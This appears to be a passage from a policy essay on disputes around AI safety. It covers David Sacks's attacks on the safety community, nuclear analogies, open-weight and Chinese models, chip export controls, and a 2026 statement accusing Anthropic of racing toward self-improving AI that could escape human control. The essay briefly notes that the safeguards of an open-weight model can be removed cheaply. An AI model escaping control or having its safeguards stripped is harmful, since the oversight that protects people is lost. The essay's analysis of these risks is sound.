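David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, attacks the safety community from nearly the opposite position. Sacks and others go further than The Cairo Review's criticism of nuclear comparisons, arguing that labs invite nationalization by making them. In October 2025, Sacks also accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would suit it.

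The labs can be both seeking favourable rules and inviting nationalization only if they have miscalculated, because a company that wants rules in its favour also wants to stay in control, and nationalization would take that control away. The charge of inviting nationalization fits Aschenbrenner better, since he compared AI to the atomic bomb and openly wanted a government project.

Amodei's reply, that people worry because the risks are real, addresses whether the comparison is true but not what officials will do with it. A fuller reply is that governments do not own everything nuclear, since American companies own and run nuclear power stations under public licences. Starr's methods developed alongside that industry, and in 2023 Khlaaf published an essay in *Time* under the headline that AI can be regulated like nuclear energy. Comparing AI with power stations leads naturally to inspections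 and safety limits. Warnings about stolen weights present a model as a weapon that must not fall into enemy hands, which encourages a comparison with bombs instead, and that comparison leads more easily to secrecy and state control.

Sacks is not neutral either. Trump reportedly postponed his order on voluntary testing of AI models after calls from Sacks and technology executives. If they object even to voluntary testing, they object to regulation in general, and a gentler metaphor would not satisfy them.

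### Open weights and the interests of large companies

If the theft of a model's weights would be a disaster, publishing the weights of a similar model must also be dangerous, because everyone would then have them. Defenders of open-weight models therefore suspect that fears of theft serve established companies, which keep their weights private and sell access. Leicht warned that expensive security requirements could also keep out new competitors.

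In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the French company Mistral made a related complaint after a report on companies' safety practices that it thought penalized open models. It argued that customers who have the weights can build in the controls they need. It also saw a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral has a commercial interest in open models, which it sells, and its statement was not about theft.

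The usual reply is that rules can exempt most developers, as Arnold's proposal and California's law do. These exemptions protect most small companies, but not one that wants to publish a model as good as the leading ones.

If theft fears mainly served closed companies, one would expect American politicians who accept those fears to turn against open weights. A House Homeland Security Committee report of November 20, 2026, by John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, is a useful test. They wrote that Chinese developers had harvested the outputs of American models and that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap", by which they meant distillation rather than stolen weights.

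Their investigation began in April with questions to companies that use Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the answers. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 of its exchanges with guests and hosts each day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought one of them would take six months to replace. Neither company had paid the models' developers. The chairmen accepted that running the models in America greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

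The committees compared Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want a national effort to build American open-weight models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) reports that they had asked whether US firms were having to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. A bill that Congress advanced in September would similarly promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

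The defenders of open weights are only partly right. A ban on Chinese models would bring more customers to American companies, including those that keep their weights private. But the subsidised American open models that the chairmen proposed out of fear of China would compete with the companies that keep their weights private.

The report also shows how a national framing can distract from the danger. The chairmen warn that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattack tools, and that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars because its weights are public. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would have the same weakness, and Chinese intelligence could download it for free.

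### The quarrel over export controls

The safety community's longest argument about China is over chips. Many of its policy specialists supported American limits on chip exports, as did China hawks, who want a harder line against Beijing. People who wanted to slow dangerous AI could back the same policy as people who wanted America to win, without agreeing on its purpose.

Opponents of export controls within the safety community see them as a declaration of hostility that pushes the US and Chinese economies apart, leaving each country with less to lose from an arms race. They also argue that racing is a bad bet unless advanced AI is almost certain to be easy to control. Some supporters disagree because they think a superintelligence that obeyed the Chinese government would be nearly as bad as one that nobody controlled. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how hard the technical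 problem is and partly about how bad life under Chinese dominance would be.

The researcher Zilan Qian raised another objection in her essay "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". She argued that Americans who call export controls "AI safety" make it harder to advance AI safety in China. As evidence, she described American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese people and assumed those people would want to help.

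*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply by someone who works on the controls, accepts much of this. It agrees that the controls create winners and losers and that nobody should expect Chinese researchers to support them. But it argues that if dangerous AI becomes more likely as more people can build it, limiting chips reduces the danger whatever the motives of those who impose the limits. It compares this with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments can oppose while cooperating on the safety of power stations. The comparison is incomplete because the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons promised countries civilian technology in return for giving up the bomb, and chip controls offer China nothing similar.

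The reply proposes to address the problem of neutrality through a division of labour, in which RAND or the American government can work on controls while other organisations, such as METR or the Chinese group Concordia AI, build relationships. This might work if foreigners see these groups as separate, but it would work less well if the groups share donors and staff, or if a Chinese official regards them all as parts of one American campaign. The reply also suggests a compromise in which China could not buy advanced chips but could rent computing power abroad, under monitoring for dangerous uses. American policy has since moved the other way, with the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

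The community's record on China is more varied than its critics tend to acknowledge. One example is Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose founding director, Jason Matheny, had earlier worked on catastrophic risks at Oxford. People who followed the centre's early work remember it for showing that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed. Some of those involved thought that false fears would feed an arms race. In 2023 Helen Toner, one of its researchers, argued with two colleagues in *Foreign Affairs* that China's language models were overrated and that regulation would not make America lose its lead. But the centre also published recommendations for chip controls, and Matheny urged Congress in 2020 to restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment. These positions are consistent, since an analyst could believe both that China was behind and that America should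 keep it behind, but only the first belief would reassure a Chinese reader.

The evidence on how far hawkish views spread through the community is mostly rumour. Some members believe that its policy specialists are more hawkish than everyone else, perhaps because sounding soft on China hurts their standing in Washington. Others remember that around 2022 the community commonly believed America had to beat China. These are personal impressions, sometimes second-hand, and they conflict.

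The claim that any of this has reduced trust in the community is plausible, but the evidence for it is hardly better. Qian's stories and Yao Shunyu's departure from Anthropic show that particular people minded. Nobody seems to have surveyed Chinese AI researchers before and after the arguments about theft became common, and Chinese officials had plenty of other reasons for suspicion.

### The statement against Anthropic

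In November 2026, parts of the safety community publicly turned against Anthropic, the company most closely associated with it. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the effort. It published the statement the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

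The signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" became a leading voice of the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, also signed. Other signatories include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Rumman Chowdhury, known for work on present-day harms from AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls this a "rare coalition".

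The statement is good evidence that the safety community does not simply speak for Anthropic. It also shows that safety researchers can work with some of their fiercest critics when the subject is a company's power. Their reasons probably differ, since Soares wants Anthropic to stop building superintelligence and Verdon does not. Some signatories also have business interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI and now runs another AI company.

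The statement does not mention China, spies or stolen weights, so it does not show that the signatories agree about any of them. A person can be independent of every AI company and still see the future of AI mainly as a contest between states. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes deterring rivals by sabotage. Khlaaf and Myers West cite an article by Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt on the "nuclear-level risk" of superintelligence as an example of the arms-race thinking they oppose.
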